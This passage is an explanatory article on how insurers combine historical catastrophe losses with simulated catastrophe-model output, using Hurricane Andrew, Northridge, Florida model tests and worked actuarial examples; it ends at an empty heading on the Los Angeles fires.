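# Combining catastrophe models with historical losses to estimate the frequency of rare, severe events

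## Why insurers need both past losses and simulated disasters

Insurers that cover property against disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes need to estimate how often these events will happen and how much they will cost. They use historical loss data and catastrophe models. Historical loss data are records of losses from past events, either the insurer's own or the whole industry's. A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of many possible events, with an annual frequency and an estimated loss for each. Actuaries, who calculate insurance rates, use both to set the catastrophe load, the part of a rate that pays for catastrophes.

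Kitchen fires happen every week, so an actuary can project next year's cost from the last few years of claims, adjusted for inflation, without simulation. Severe earthquakes are too rare for this method. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. An insurer can't get the right annual cost by averaging 25 years of its own losses. There is about a 78% chance that the disaster never happened in that time, and a rate based on those records alone would then include nothing for it. If it happened once, the average would overstate its annual cost fourfold.

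Waiting for more data is rarely practical. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) notes that the last major earthquakes in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, were in 1811 and 1812, and that 150 years of Texas experience include no Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, although one could clearly strike there. Older losses also become less relevant as exposure changes (the amount of property or activity that could suffer a loss in a period). Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986) gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates for a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. Inflation explained only a small part of the increase, as far more property was at risk by then.

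### Andrew and Northridge

Most American property insurers nevertheless relied on their loss history until the early 1990s, usually on the ratio of catastrophe losses to other losses over twenty or thirty years. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. The next most expensive hurricane in a Los Angeles Times (1994) list was Hugo, in 1989, at $4.2 billion. Before Hugo, according to Churney and Ma (2012), no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion. Counts of the insurers that failed after Andrew differ. The Academy gives nine, Churney and Ma give 11, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites an industry count of at least 16 over 1992 and 1993.

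Karen Clark, who wrote the 1986 paper, founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987. Clark says in Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the firm had about 30 clients when Andrew hit. Within hours of landfall, AIR estimated an insured loss of about $13 billion, while early industry projections were in the mid-single-digit billions. Churney and Ma, who worked for AIR and had an interest in defending its model, write that the firm's simulated storms already included Florida hurricanes with insured losses above $40 billion.

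The $13 billion estimate established the reputation of catastrophe models, but it showed only that AIR's model could estimate losses well for a hurricane that had already happened. It did not test whether the model could estimate how often such hurricanes occur.

The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. By 2001 insurers had paid $15.3 billion in claims, nearly four times the $3.95 billion in earthquake premiums they had collected in California from 1969 to 1994, according to Insurance Journal's *PIFC Looks Back on the Seven Years Since the Northridge Quake* (2001). *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California* (Roth, 1998) puts the insured loss lower, at $12.5 billion, and warns against comparing it with decades of old premiums, because so few buildings had earthquake cover in earlier years. The ratio therefore exaggerates how badly insurers had priced each policy,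 but it does show how little their past income and claims had prepared them for the loss. The loss also took time to measure. The industry's estimate was $2.5 billion in February 1994 and did not reach $12.5 billion until July 1995.

Roth reports that up to 90% of insurers in a California Insurance Department survey reacted by stopping or restricting sales of new homeowners' policies, because state law required them to offer earthquake cover with each one. Over the following years, catastrophe models came into general use for setting rates, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and judging whether a company held enough capital.

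The Actuarial Standards Board's draft standard, *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), treats Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake as proof that historical insurance data alone are not enough, but it also warns that some model results are unreliable or unfit for their purpose. Actuaries still need real losses to check a model's assumptions, adjust its output and combine with its results.

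### How a catastrophe model works

The structure of catastrophe models has changed little since the 1980s. In August 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted an introductory guide to them. The guide, which is part of NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), describes hazard, vulnerability, exposure and financial modules. Clark's 1986 hurricane model illustrates how these modules work.

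Catastrophe modelling begins with a set of simulated events. Each has a size, a location, a path and an annual rate, which is the average number of times per year that the modeller expects it to occur. Clark started from 86 years of weather records, 1900 to 1985, in which 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States. For each simulated year, the model drew a number of hurricanes from a statistical distribution that fitted those records, and then drew a landfall point for each storm. Several stretches of coast had no hurricane on record but could still be at risk, so Clark smoothed the counts across neighbouring stretches to include storms from elsewhere on the coast in the estimated rate there.

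The next step is to estimate local intensity, which is wind speed for a hurricane and ground shaking for an earthquake. Clark's model gave each storm a central pressure, a radius of maximum winds, a forward speed and a direction of travel, and used them to calculate the wind in every affected postal area. The wind weakened with distance from the band of strongest winds and with time since landfall.

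A damage function then converts intensity into building damage. For a given wind speed, it gives the average loss as a percentage of a building's value, which depends on features such as construction, age and how the roof is attached to the walls. These functions come largely from engineering studies. They need accurate exposure data, which insurers do not always have. When an address is vague or the building type is missing, the model uses a default assumption, which makes the result less certain.

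Policy terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays. If a house is insured for $300,000 and the damage function gives a loss of 10%, the damage is $30,000. With a deductible of 2% of the insured value, the owner pays the first $6,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $24,000. In the Academy's example of 100,000 hypothetical Florida homes, a 2% deductible removed about 20% of the average hurricane loss in Monroe County, at the exposed southern tip of the state. It removed 73% in inland Orange County, where winds are weaker and most losses are small.

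The insured loss for that event is the sum of the losses on all the insurer's policies. The model repeats the calculation for thousands of events. Clark simulated 2,000 years, but every storm in them came from distributions that Clark had fitted to the same 86 years of weather, within limits that meteorologists had set partly by judgement. The number of simulated years can therefore give a false impression of the evidence behind it. A simulation fills in combinations that have not yet occurred, and it can draw on physics and engineering as well as on past storms, but it cannot add observations.

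### The basic measures

A catastrophe model often produces an event loss table, which lists simulated events with their annual rates and their losses for a given portfolio. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes a second common format, which lists the events of each simulated year in turn, much like a claims history. The invented event loss table below has only three rows, while real ones have many thousands, and each of its events has a fixed loss.

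| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Rate of a loss at least this large | Chance of at least one in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | $1,000m | $10m | 0.01 | 1.0% | about 100 years |
| B | 0.04 | $200m | $8m | 0.05 | 4.9% | about 21 years |
| C | 0.20 | $20m | $4m | 0.25 | 22.1% | about 4.5 years |

The average annual loss is the long-run mean loss per year. To calculate it from an event loss table, multiply each event's rate by its loss and add the results, which here gives 10 + 8 + 4 = $22 million. Event A accounts for almost half of this, although most insurers with this portfolio would go several decades without experiencing it.

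Exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a year pass a stated amount. If the threshold is $200 million and a loss of exactly that size counts, events A and B both qualify, and their rates add up to 0.05 a year. Modellers usually assume that events arrive independently at a steady average rate, so the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no event is then exp(−0.05), and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%. This is slightly below the rate of 0.05 because a few years will contain more than one such event, but the difference hardly matters for rare events.

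The return period is one divided by the annual exceedance probability, so a loss with a 1% chance each year is a 1-in-100-year loss. This phrase misleads many people. The NAIC guide notes that such an event may occur in consecutive years or not for centuries. A 1-in-100-year event has only about a 63% chance of occurring in a given hundred years.

An exceedance probability can refer to the largest single event of a year or to the year's total, and Homer and Li warn that users often confuse them. In the invented table, only event A can cause a single loss above $200 million, and the annual chance of that is 1.0%. The year's total can also pass $200 million if B and C both occur or if B occurs twice, which raises the chance to about 1.8% and shortens the return period from about 100 years to 57. An insurer should use the 1.0% figure for reinsurance that covers single events and the 1.8% figure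 to judge whether it can survive a bad year.

In the Academy's worked examples, the premium is the sum of the average annual loss, expenses and a risk load, which is a charge for the capital that an insurer must hold against very bad years. For hurricane wind in Monroe County, the example premium is $56.81 per $1,000 of building cover. The average annual loss makes up $13.82 of this and the risk load $27.65, so the customer pays twice as much for the possibility of a very bad year as for the expected loss.

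### Frequency, severity and two kinds of uncertainty

Frequency is how often events happen, and severity is how large the loss is when they do. The average annual loss multiplies the two, so it can be the same for frequent, smaller losses and rare, larger ones. An event with a rate of 0.1 and a loss of $100 million would add $10 million to the average, the same as Event A. An insurer with $300 million of capital could absorb that event several times a generation, but Event A would ruin it.

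Evidence about severity is also easier to get than evidence about frequency. Engineers can inspect damaged roofs after any storm, and a single hurricane produces thousands of claims to compare with a damage function. But that hurricane provides only one data point for estimating how often storms like Andrew hit one stretch of coast. This is the main reason a model can estimate the cost of a recent disaster well and still be wrong about how often similar disasters occur.

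Even if the event rates were known exactly, losses would vary from year to year by chance. In the invented table, about 78% of years have no loss, and the standard deviation of the annual loss, a measure of its spread, is about $108 million, compared with a mean of $22 million. The loss from a given event is also uncertain, because two storms with the same winds will not do identical damage. Modellers call this secondary uncertainty, and real event loss tables usually include a standard deviation for each event to account for it.

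Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model's rates and damage assumptions are right. The average annual loss would be $32 million if the true rate of event A were 0.02, but $17 million if it were 0.005. Simulating another 100,000 years would not reduce this uncertainty, because every extra year would use the same assumed rate.

Past losses can settle such doubts for only some events. Event C should occur about five times in 25 years. If it never occurred, the insurer would have good reason to reject the model's rate of 0.2, because that rate gives less than a 1% chance of 25 years without the event. For event A, the chance of 25 years without the event is 78% if the rate is 0.01 and 61% if it is 0.02. The insurer would therefore learn almost nothing from such a record about which rate is right, even though the choice between them changes the average annual loss by $10 million.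 Real losses are thus the better guide to common, moderate events. For rare, severe events, the insurer gets most of its information from the model, which is also the source of most of the uncertainty.

Insurers that use both past losses and simulated disasters have to prepare the loss record, run and test the model, deal with models that disagree, and then join or weight the results in a way regulators will accept. Whether the same methods could estimate the frequency of severe AI incidents depends on what loss data and models exist for them.

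## Preparing the historical loss record

An actuary can't compare a hurricane loss from 1965 with one from last year, or with a model's output, until both are on the same basis. Actuaries usually decide first what counts as a catastrophe, then separate those losses from the rest, restate them to reflect today's prices, exposure and building standards, and choose how many years to use.

### Separating catastrophes from ordinary losses

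*Catastrophe Ratemaking* (Walters, 2007) defines a catastrophe as an event so large and infrequent that its losses would severely distort a normal rate review. Insurers turn this definition into a rule, such as a minimum industry loss in dollars, which affects which events are in the record. The data in *An Actuarial Approach to Property Catastrophe Cover Rating* (Gogol, 1994) come from Property Claim Services (PCS), which estimates the American insurance industry's loss from each catastrophe. They include events of at least $1 million through 1981 but only those of at least $5 million from 1982, so a simple count of catastrophes would drop in 1982 even if the weather stayed the same. Inflation raises the count while a threshold stays fixed, because smaller and smaller storms reach it. In a draft standard, the Actuarial Standards Board asks actuaries to apply the same criteria throughout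 the record and to adjust for any material inconsistency.

The actuary then replaces the catastrophe losses in recent experience with a long-term provision. Ordinary losses must also be adjusted for claims that are still open and for cost increases up to the period the new rates will cover. If a catastrophe model already gives final losses at future costs, Werner and Modlin (2016) warn in *Basic Ratemaking* against adding them before making these adjustments, because the modelled losses would then be inflated twice.

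Catastrophe claims are also slow to settle, as they were after the Northridge earthquake. PCS makes its estimates within days of an event and leaves out some kinds of loss, so Gogol multiplied the estimates by 1.33 on average to reach the final insured cost.

### Restating old losses at today's values

The next step is normalisation, which means estimating what a past event would cost if it happened now. In *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025) multiply the original damage by three factors, for inflation, growth in real wealth per person and population growth in the affected counties. Hurricane Alicia did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. Multiplying this by the factors up to 2022, which are 2.48, 2.07 and 1.87, gives normalised damage of $28.8 billion. Adjusting for inflation alone would give $7.4 billion. A second version of the method,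 which counts homes instead of people, gives about $29 billion.

Those figures cover all economic damage. An insurer can adjust its own losses more precisely because it knows how much property it insured each year. Hays and Farris, in *Pricing the Catastrophe Exposure in Homeowners Ratemaking*, measure exposure in units of $1,000 of building cover in force for one year. A single house insured for $100,000 in 1974 counts as 100 units, and twelve houses insured for $240,000 each in 1988 count as 2,880, or 28.8 times the exposure. As an example, they restate a hypothetical insurer's hurricane losses at 1988 exposure. The adjustment raises the 1965 losses from $2.0 million to $106.3 million, moving them from seventh-largest to second-largest in the 30-year record.

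Building standards are harder to allow for. Muller and colleagues normalise losses as if a modern house were as easy to damage as one from 1926, although Florida now has some of the strictest building codes in the country. They think stronger houses built after Hurricane Charley in 2004 probably reduced the losses from Hurricane Ian in 2022. Flood defences raise the same problem. Hurricane Katrina's normalised damage is $234 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re ran Katrina's wind and storm surge through a catastrophe model with 2020 exposure and New Orleans's improved defences, and estimated that the cost could exceed $175 billion. The new defences explain some of the difference, as do inflation and wealth growth between 2020 and 2022.

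As the Swiss Re calculation suggests, the most thorough way to restate an old storm's losses is to run the storm through a model's damage functions for today's buildings. Because the result is partly a model estimate, it is less useful as an independent check on that model.

### How a small trend error grows

Many insurers apply a single annual trend to old losses instead of separate factors. Catastrophe records cover much longer periods than other insurance data, so small errors in the trend compound for longer. The table shows the effect on a $10 million loss if costs have grown by 5% a year but the actuary assumes 4%.

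| Age of the loss | Restated at 4% | Restated at 5% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $12.2m | $12.8m | 5% |
| 10 years | $14.8m | $16.3m | 9% |
| 20 years | $21.9m | $26.5m | 17% |
| 30 years | $32.4m | $43.2m | 25% |

Catastrophe losses are spread unevenly over time, so the size of the error depends on when they occurred. If the one great storm in a 30-year record came in the first year, almost the whole catastrophe load would be about 25% too low, whereas the average would be about 13.5% too low if losses were spread evenly.

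Researchers currently disagree about whether American hurricane damage has risen after normalisation for inflation, wealth and population. Several studies since 1998, including one by Weinkle and colleagues in 2018, found no upward trend. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, found that normalised damage had grown by about 1.06% a year since 1900, more than tripling over the period. They attribute much of the growth, though not all, to climate change. If they are right about the growth rate, an insurer that adjusts a 30-year-old hurricane loss only for those three factors will understate today's equivalent by more than a quarter.

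Much of the argument is about data. Willoughby and colleagues used a dataset from the insurance manager ICAT, which puts Katrina's original damage at $125 billion, in line with the National Hurricane Center. They criticise the 2018 dataset for using $82 billion for Katrina and for including 39 storms that have normalised damage but no original damage figure. Pielke introduced this kind of normalisation with Landsea in 1998 and worked on the 2018 study. He calls the ICAT dataset "fake" and wants researchers to stop using it. Willoughby and colleagues answered in *Reply to Pielke (2025)* that Pielke had once recommended it.

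Willoughby and colleagues count about 5.75 damaging storms per five years before 1940 and 13.47 afterwards, partly because people recorded fewer of the early ones. They argue that the missing storms were mostly too small to affect the totals much. Muller and colleagues are more cautious and decline to fit any trend, because their sources range from early Red Cross estimates and press reports to modern flood insurance claims.

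Newer estimates still disagree. Mooney, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023*, extended the earlier dataset from 50 storms to 201 and weighted population and housing growth by the area of strongest winds. Their estimates rank the Great Miami hurricane of 1926 above Katrina, which the 2025 study's main ranking had put first by $56 billion. Pielke wrote for AEI, a Washington think tank, that a new version of the 2018 series was in preparation, with much higher preliminary values. Future updates may have less official data to draw on because the US weather agency NOAA stopped producing its estimates of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025, as The Invading Sea reported.

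Actuaries usually can't wait until this dispute ends, so it is sensible to calculate the load with and without the extra point of trend and compare the results.

### Two older methods

Before catastrophe models, the usual method was to estimate catastrophe losses from their long-run ratio to ordinary losses. Hays and Farris calculate this ratio for one state from 1967 to 1988. They divide each year's catastrophe losses by its ordinary losses and average the results, which gives 23.2%. The insurer expects ordinary losses of $194.74 per house, so the catastrophe load is 0.232 × $194.74, or $45.18 per house.

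That average depends heavily on 1979, when catastrophe losses were 232% of ordinary losses. Without that year it would be 13.2%.

The excess wind procedure limits this effect. It came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which develops rating methods for American insurers, and Bradshaw and Homan, in *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads*, set out its rules:

1. Divide each year's wind losses by its non-wind losses, and find the median of these ratios.
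2. Call a year "excess" if its ratio is more than 1.5 times the median and also above 0.25.
3. For each excess year, subtract the median from the ratio. Give all other years a value of zero.
4. Average these values over all the years, and multiply by the average share of non-wind losses in what remains after removing the excess.

In the Connecticut data for 1961 to 1989, the median ratio is 0.052 and only 1985 qualifies, with a ratio of 0.471, which exceeds the median by about 0.42. Spreading this excess over 29 years gives 0.0145, and multiplying by the non-wind share of 0.939 gives a load of about 1.4% on other losses. Because the cut-off is abrupt, 1989 added nothing to the load, even though its wind losses were $2.3 million, against $2.8 million in 1985. The insurer's other losses had grown so much that the 1989 ratio was only 0.219.

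The two methods can disagree widely. When Hays and Farris applied both to the same 22 years, the long-run ratio implied a 10.9% cut in the insurer's rates, and the excess wind procedure implied a 23.7% cut.

Both methods also use ordinary losses as a stand-in for exposure. If burglaries and liability claims fall, the catastrophe load falls with them, even if just as many homes are exposed to storms. In Hays and Farris's example, the long-run ratio method reduced the load per policy by 3.6% while the average insured value rose by 4.6%. Hays and Farris proposed dividing catastrophe losses by the amount of insurance in force instead, which corrects this fault but still relies on the same few decades of events.

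Bradshaw and Homan thought the procedure's main flaw was its reliance on the past. Florida's previous thirty years had been unusually quiet. In South Carolina, the procedure treated Hurricane Hugo as a once-in-thirty-years storm, when experts thought once a century or less often was more likely. To see how much a short record could leave out, they added one simulated fifty-year storm to the Connecticut data, and the load rose from 1.4% to 3.8%.

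### What twenty years can show

Event A in the previous section's invented table has a rate of 0.01, and the right provision for it is $10 million a year. Suppose an insurer has a perfectly restated 20-year record, the averaging period California has long used. It should expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 occurrences in that time. The chance of none is exp(−0.2), or about 82%, and the insurer would then estimate a rate of zero. The chance of exactly one is about 16%, and the estimate would then be 1/20 = 0.05, five times too high, with a provision of $50 million. In the remaining 2% of cases, the estimate is at least ten times too high. No 20-year record can give the correct rate. The estimates would be correct on average over many independent records, but the insurer has only one.

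A record with no events still sets an upper limit on the event rate. If the true rate is λ per year, the chance of n years without an event is exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving exp(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. For 20 quiet years the bound is 0.15, or about one event every seven years. If the true rate is 0.01, the insurer can't use its own 20-year record to rule out a rate 15 times as high. It would need 300 quiet years to bring the bound down to 0.01.

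Estimating a rate precisely takes even longer. The standard error, as a share of the rate, is one divided by the square root of the expected number of events. An insurer that wants a standard error of 25% needs about 16 events, which takes 80 years for event C, with a rate of 0.2, and 1,600 years for event A. All these calculations also assume a constant rate.

### A long record or a short one

The obvious remedy is to use more years, but the number needed depends on the peril. Walters reports that actuaries have traditionally considered 20 or 30 years enough for tornadoes and hail across a whole state, though not for smaller territories. For flood, the traditional minimum was 100 years. Walters thinks even 150 years is too short for hurricanes.

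The ISO procedure used only about 30 years of losses because earlier homeowners' policies covered different things from modern ones. Each added decade also makes the result more dependent on the trend assumption.

A short loss record can mislead insurers if it covers an unusually quiet period. According to Dietz and Niehörster (2019), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, the Atlantic averaged 2.2 intense hurricanes (Category 3 or above) a year between 1944 and 1991, but only 1.5 a year between about 1971 and 1991, which implies an average of about 2.7 from 1944 to 1970. Dietz and Niehörster write that a number of insurers and reinsurers failed after Hurricane Andrew mainly because they had relied on losses from the two quiet decades before it. Insured values also rose during those decades, so these companies underestimated both how often storms would occur and how much property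 was at risk.

At a steady rate of 2.2 a year, the 21 years from 1971 should have had about 46 intense hurricanes, but they had about 32. Chance would produce a shortfall that large only about 2% of the time. That percentage is a little too low, because people singled out this period after seeing that it was quiet, but the shortfall still suggests that the underlying rate may have changed. Willoughby and colleagues describe warm and cool phases of the Atlantic that last for decades. The ocean was in a cool phase, with fewer major hurricanes, from the early 1960s until 1995, and has been in a warm one since. Scientists still dispute what causes these phases and whether they are a real cycle.

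For an insurer, a long average may therefore be wrong for the coming year even if it is right for the century. A short average fits current conditions better if the phase continues, but it has more sampling error and is badly wrong once the phase ends. Under the draft standard, actuaries should use professional judgement to choose the period and consider how much the answer depends on it. If moving the starting year by five years doubles the load, the record can't support a precise figure.

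Actuaries can avoid part of this choice by estimating frequency and severity from different periods. Weather records contain about 270 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1850 and 2000, and a storm's date and track don't need adjusting for inflation. The actuary can count storms over the long period and estimate the cost per storm from recent claims. Modellers set event rates in much the same way, so a load calculated like this relies on some of the same evidence as the models.

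### Pooling regions and insurers

Analysts can also get more data by borrowing it from elsewhere. Hays and Farris had 38 hurricanes in 30 years for their hypothetical insurer. They considered this too few to estimate losses for any single state, so they calculated one hurricane provision for the whole company and divided it among groups of coastal states. Krakowski (2003), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Modeled Catastrophes on Homeowners Experience*, examines ways to use other states' data for catastrophes that the simulation models of the time did not cover, mainly wind.

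Gogol's study, a fuller example, uses PCS losses from 1949 to 1989 for 28 regions of the continental United States. To compare regions of different sizes, Gogol divided each loss by the region's "catastrophe premium", a weighted total that includes, for example, 20% of homeowners' premiums and all earthquake premiums. Gogol then counted the catastrophes in four size classes and used regression to relate the counts to each region's latitude, longitude, area and, for the largest class, distance from the coast. The regression smooths out some of the random variation in the counts. Gogol then used a credibility formula to average each region's smoothed count with its actual count. The table gives results for the largest class, losses above 64% of catastrophe premium.

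| Region | Recorded in 41 years | Smoothed | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 5 | 4.45 | 4.67 |
| Texas | 3 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Tennessee, Arkansas and Oklahoma | 0 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| California | 0 | 1.71 | 1.03 |

Tennessee, Arkansas and Oklahoma had no catastrophe of this size in 41 years, but their estimated frequency under this method is about one every 37 years. This is more believable than a frequency of zero because states with similar geography did have such losses. After adjusting for individual insurers, Gogol found that the estimates matched two reinsurers' results over 20 and 12 years reasonably well. The match is only modest support for the method because Gogol chose several of the weights and adjustments partly by judgement.

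Pooling works best when the regions are alike and their losses are independent. Eleven of Gogol's 28 regions are combinations of the other 17, so they add no new events. One hurricane can also cause losses in several neighbouring regions. Pooling insurers in the same place adds even less information about frequency. A hundred companies with 20-year records in Florida have plenty of claims for estimating damage, but their records all cover the same 20 years of weather. If those years were 1971 to 1991, every company's record understates how often hurricanes occur, as do the records of other states on the Atlantic coast.

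Pooling also cannot supply an event that is missing from all the data. Gogol's record begins 43 years after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. California's smoothed figure of 1.71 comes from a regression fitted mostly to storms, with no information about geological faults. Gogol acknowledged that experts widely believed California's true expected losses were higher than any estimate from this record.

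## Running the model and testing it against real losses

To run a catastrophe model, an insurer supplies a list of its current policies. The model simulates storms hitting today's houses at today's insured values, so the insurer avoids most of the adjustments that old losses need.

*The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (Florida International University, 2025) describes a run of the model, which a group led by the university built with state funding. The model calculates wind, damage and insured loss policy by policy for each storm in more than 60,000 simulated years. Before applying the policy limit, it adds an allowance for higher repair prices after a disaster. Analysts often convert the average annual loss to a loss cost, the expected annual loss per $1,000 of cover.

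Florida has regulated such models since 1995, when its legislature created an expert panel, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge them. The commission's current rules, in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025), require enough simulated years to keep sampling error, the error from simulating too few years, below 2.5% of the loss cost in each county. In the first section's invented portfolio, the standard deviation of the annual loss is 4.91 times the mean, so this rule would require (4.91 ÷ 0.025)², or about 38,600 simulated years.

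### Data quality and settings

Errors in the policy list cause errors in the results. According to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), which covers a three-day audit of the public model, the university removes policies with incomplete addresses and asks its clients about problems in their data. If an insurer doesn't correct those addresses, the modelled total will leave out losses on those policies.

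Missing building details can also bias the estimate. In part of Florida, the public model gave some houses built in 2007 a higher loss cost than similar houses built in 1998. Florida International University traced this to the test data, which listed the newer houses' features but left the older houses' features unknown. The model's defaults for unknown features were more favourable than the features listed for the newer houses. An insurer could therefore lower its estimated losses by leaving fields blank.

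The user also has to choose settings, including the event rates. Version 23 of the Moody's RMS hurricane model offers long-term rates, higher medium-term rates that reflect recent Atlantic activity, and five alternative sets, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024). Choosing the medium-term rates can add another 2% to 5% to the change in modelled losses.

### Costs the model may leave out

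After a large disaster, builders and materials become scarce and repair prices rise. Insurers call this demand surge, and Florida's standards require hurricane models to include it. The standards exclude future inflation, claims expenses such as adjusters' fees, and flood damage, including damage from storm surge (seawater that a hurricane drives ashore). They also exclude losses from tropical storms that are below hurricane strength when they strike or pass Florida. An insurer that expects to pay any of these excluded costs has to provide for them separately.

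Omitting a peril can substantially lower a model's estimated loss. In a worked example from the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a set of seminar slides, adding storm surge raises the average annual hurricane loss by 18.5% in one model and by 6% in another.

Models have also usually left out the cost of lawsuits over claims. Reinsurance News' *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 4.0 certified in Florida* describes that model, from Karen Clark's later firm, as the first certified one to account explicitly for excess litigation. Version 23 of the Moody's model lets users add sources of loss that it does not simulate, according to Reinsurance News' *Moody's RMS receives FCHLPM approval for version 23*. But adding a separate charge for litigation would count legal costs twice if the modeller fitted the damage functions to claims that already included them.

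Comparing a model with real losses requires the same care. Suppose a model that excludes expenses estimates $100 million for a past hurricane, and the insurer's accounts show $112 million, including $12 million in adjusters' fees. The estimate is exactly right, but a direct comparison would make it look 11% too low.

### Comparing event rates

Florida's Form M-1 compares a model's annual hurricane rates with the recorded rates, statewide and by region. The table gives the commission's count of Florida landfalls over 125 years. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming landfalls follow a Poisson distribution.

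| Category | Recorded landfalls | Annual rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.208 | 0.136 to 0.305 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.136 | 0.079 to 0.218 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.128 | 0.073 to 0.208 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.104 | 0.055 to 0.178 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.070 |

A modelled rate for Category 1 hurricanes would fall outside the interval if it were more than about 35% below or 47% above the recorded rate. For Category 5, any rate from about once in 200 years to once in 14 years would fit the record. The form is even less informative for single regions. Southwest Florida has no recorded Category 5 landfall, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/125, or 0.024 a year, which equals the recorded rate for the whole state.

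Form M-4 tests how hurricanes cluster within years. Florida had no landfalls in 74 of the 125 years, one in 31, two in 16 and three in 4. A Poisson distribution with the same average of 0.6 landfalls a year would give about 69, 41, 12 and 2 years. The record therefore has more years with no landfalls and more with two or three, which matters to an insurer that must survive two hurricanes in one season. But under a Poisson distribution, at least this much clustering would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the record doesn't rule that distribution out.

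Modellers must report formal statistics for such comparisons. In an earlier review, the commission's auditors (2023) noted that KCC had left out the goodness-of-fit statistic for annual landfall frequency, which measures how well the modelled distribution matches the record.

### Comparing losses from past storms

Standard S-5 tests severity. The model must estimate losses from past hurricanes without bias, using data from more than two insurers, including Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The comparison must include Irma, Michael and Ian, and the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton as far as data are available.

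The Casualty Actuarial Society slides include a completed comparison of the RMS model's estimates for Florida homes with industry losses restated at 2011 values. The comparison comes from an earlier round of Florida reviews.

| Hurricane | Restated loss | Modelled loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew (1992) | $38,883m | $38,175m | −1.8% |
| Erin (1995) | $815m | $603m | −26.0% |
| Opal (1995) | $3,168m | $1,343m | −57.6% |
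| Georges (1998) | $570m | $180m | −68.4% |
| Charley (2004) | $7,646m | $8,602m | +12.5% |
| Ivan (2004) | $5,039m | $1,355m | −73.1% |
| Jeanne and Frances (2004) | $8,688m | $11,583m | +33.3% |
| Wilma (2005) | $10,908m | $11,548m | +5.9% |
| Katrina (2005) | $594m | $783m | +31.8% |
| Dennis (2005) | $794m | $554m | −30.2% |
| All | $77,105m | $74,726m | −3.1% |

The model's total is only 3.1% too low, but the average absolute error per row is 34%. Andrew alone accounts for half of the restated total, and the overestimate for Jeanne and Frances offsets most of the underestimate for Ivan. An insurer could reasonably use this model to estimate its losses over many storms, but it shouldn't expect an accurate estimate of its loss from the next storm.

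Newer claims of accuracy come mostly from the modelling firms. Moody's RMS (2023) states that Version 23 came within 3% of clients' losses for a group of events it selected, and within 10% of industry losses for the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020. These figures would be more convincing if someone with no commercial interest in the model had chosen the storms.

For the public model, Florida International University lists about 575,000 claims on personal homes, worth $7.7 billion, but they come from only eight hurricanes between 1992 and 2005. The claims vary so much between storms and between companies that the developers do not try to fit the damage functions closely to them. They derive the functions from engineering simulations of roofs, walls, doors and windows, and the model extrapolates interior damage from exterior damage. The commission's auditors recorded that the developers had not checked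 the predictions for interiors and utilities against any damage observed after 2004. Repair costs came from 2008 price data. The auditors nevertheless verified that the model met the standard on the age of its data.

### Comparing average annual losses

Form S-5, which is separate from Standard S-5, compares the statewide average annual loss from simulated storms with that from recorded storms. To calculate the second figure, the modeller runs the recorded hurricanes through the model with current exposure and averages the results over the years of the record, so it is not an average of real claims. The form also requires a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two figures.

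The 2014 slides give both figures for five model versions from four firms. The historical averages for Florida homes range from $2.67 billion to $4.13 billion a year, and the simulated averages from $3.26 billion to $5.28 billion. The simulated average is 16% to 30% higher than the historical one in every version. The historical averages differ by as much as 55% because each firm applied its own damage functions to past storms. The form mainly tests the simulated event set, because if a firm's damage functions overstated damage by 50%, both of its averages would be too high and the comparison would not reveal the error.

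The slides attribute the gap to the short record, the limited range of storms in it, and the skewed distribution of losses. Rare storms account for much of the true average, so a record of this length will more often have too few of them than too many. If Florida's losses were as volatile as those of the invented portfolio, a 125-year average would have a standard error of 4.91 ÷ √125, or 44% of the mean. With half that volatility, it would still be 22%. The historical average is at most 23% below the simulated one in the slides, about one standard error in the less volatile case. The record therefore can't show whether the simulated averages are too high or Florida has been lucky.

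California has similar tests for wildfire models. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) includes forms for annual fire frequency and burned area, losses from selected past fires, and historical versus modelled average annual loss. Its reference record of fires covers only 1970 to 2020, less than half the length of Florida's hurricane record.

### The Los Angeles fires

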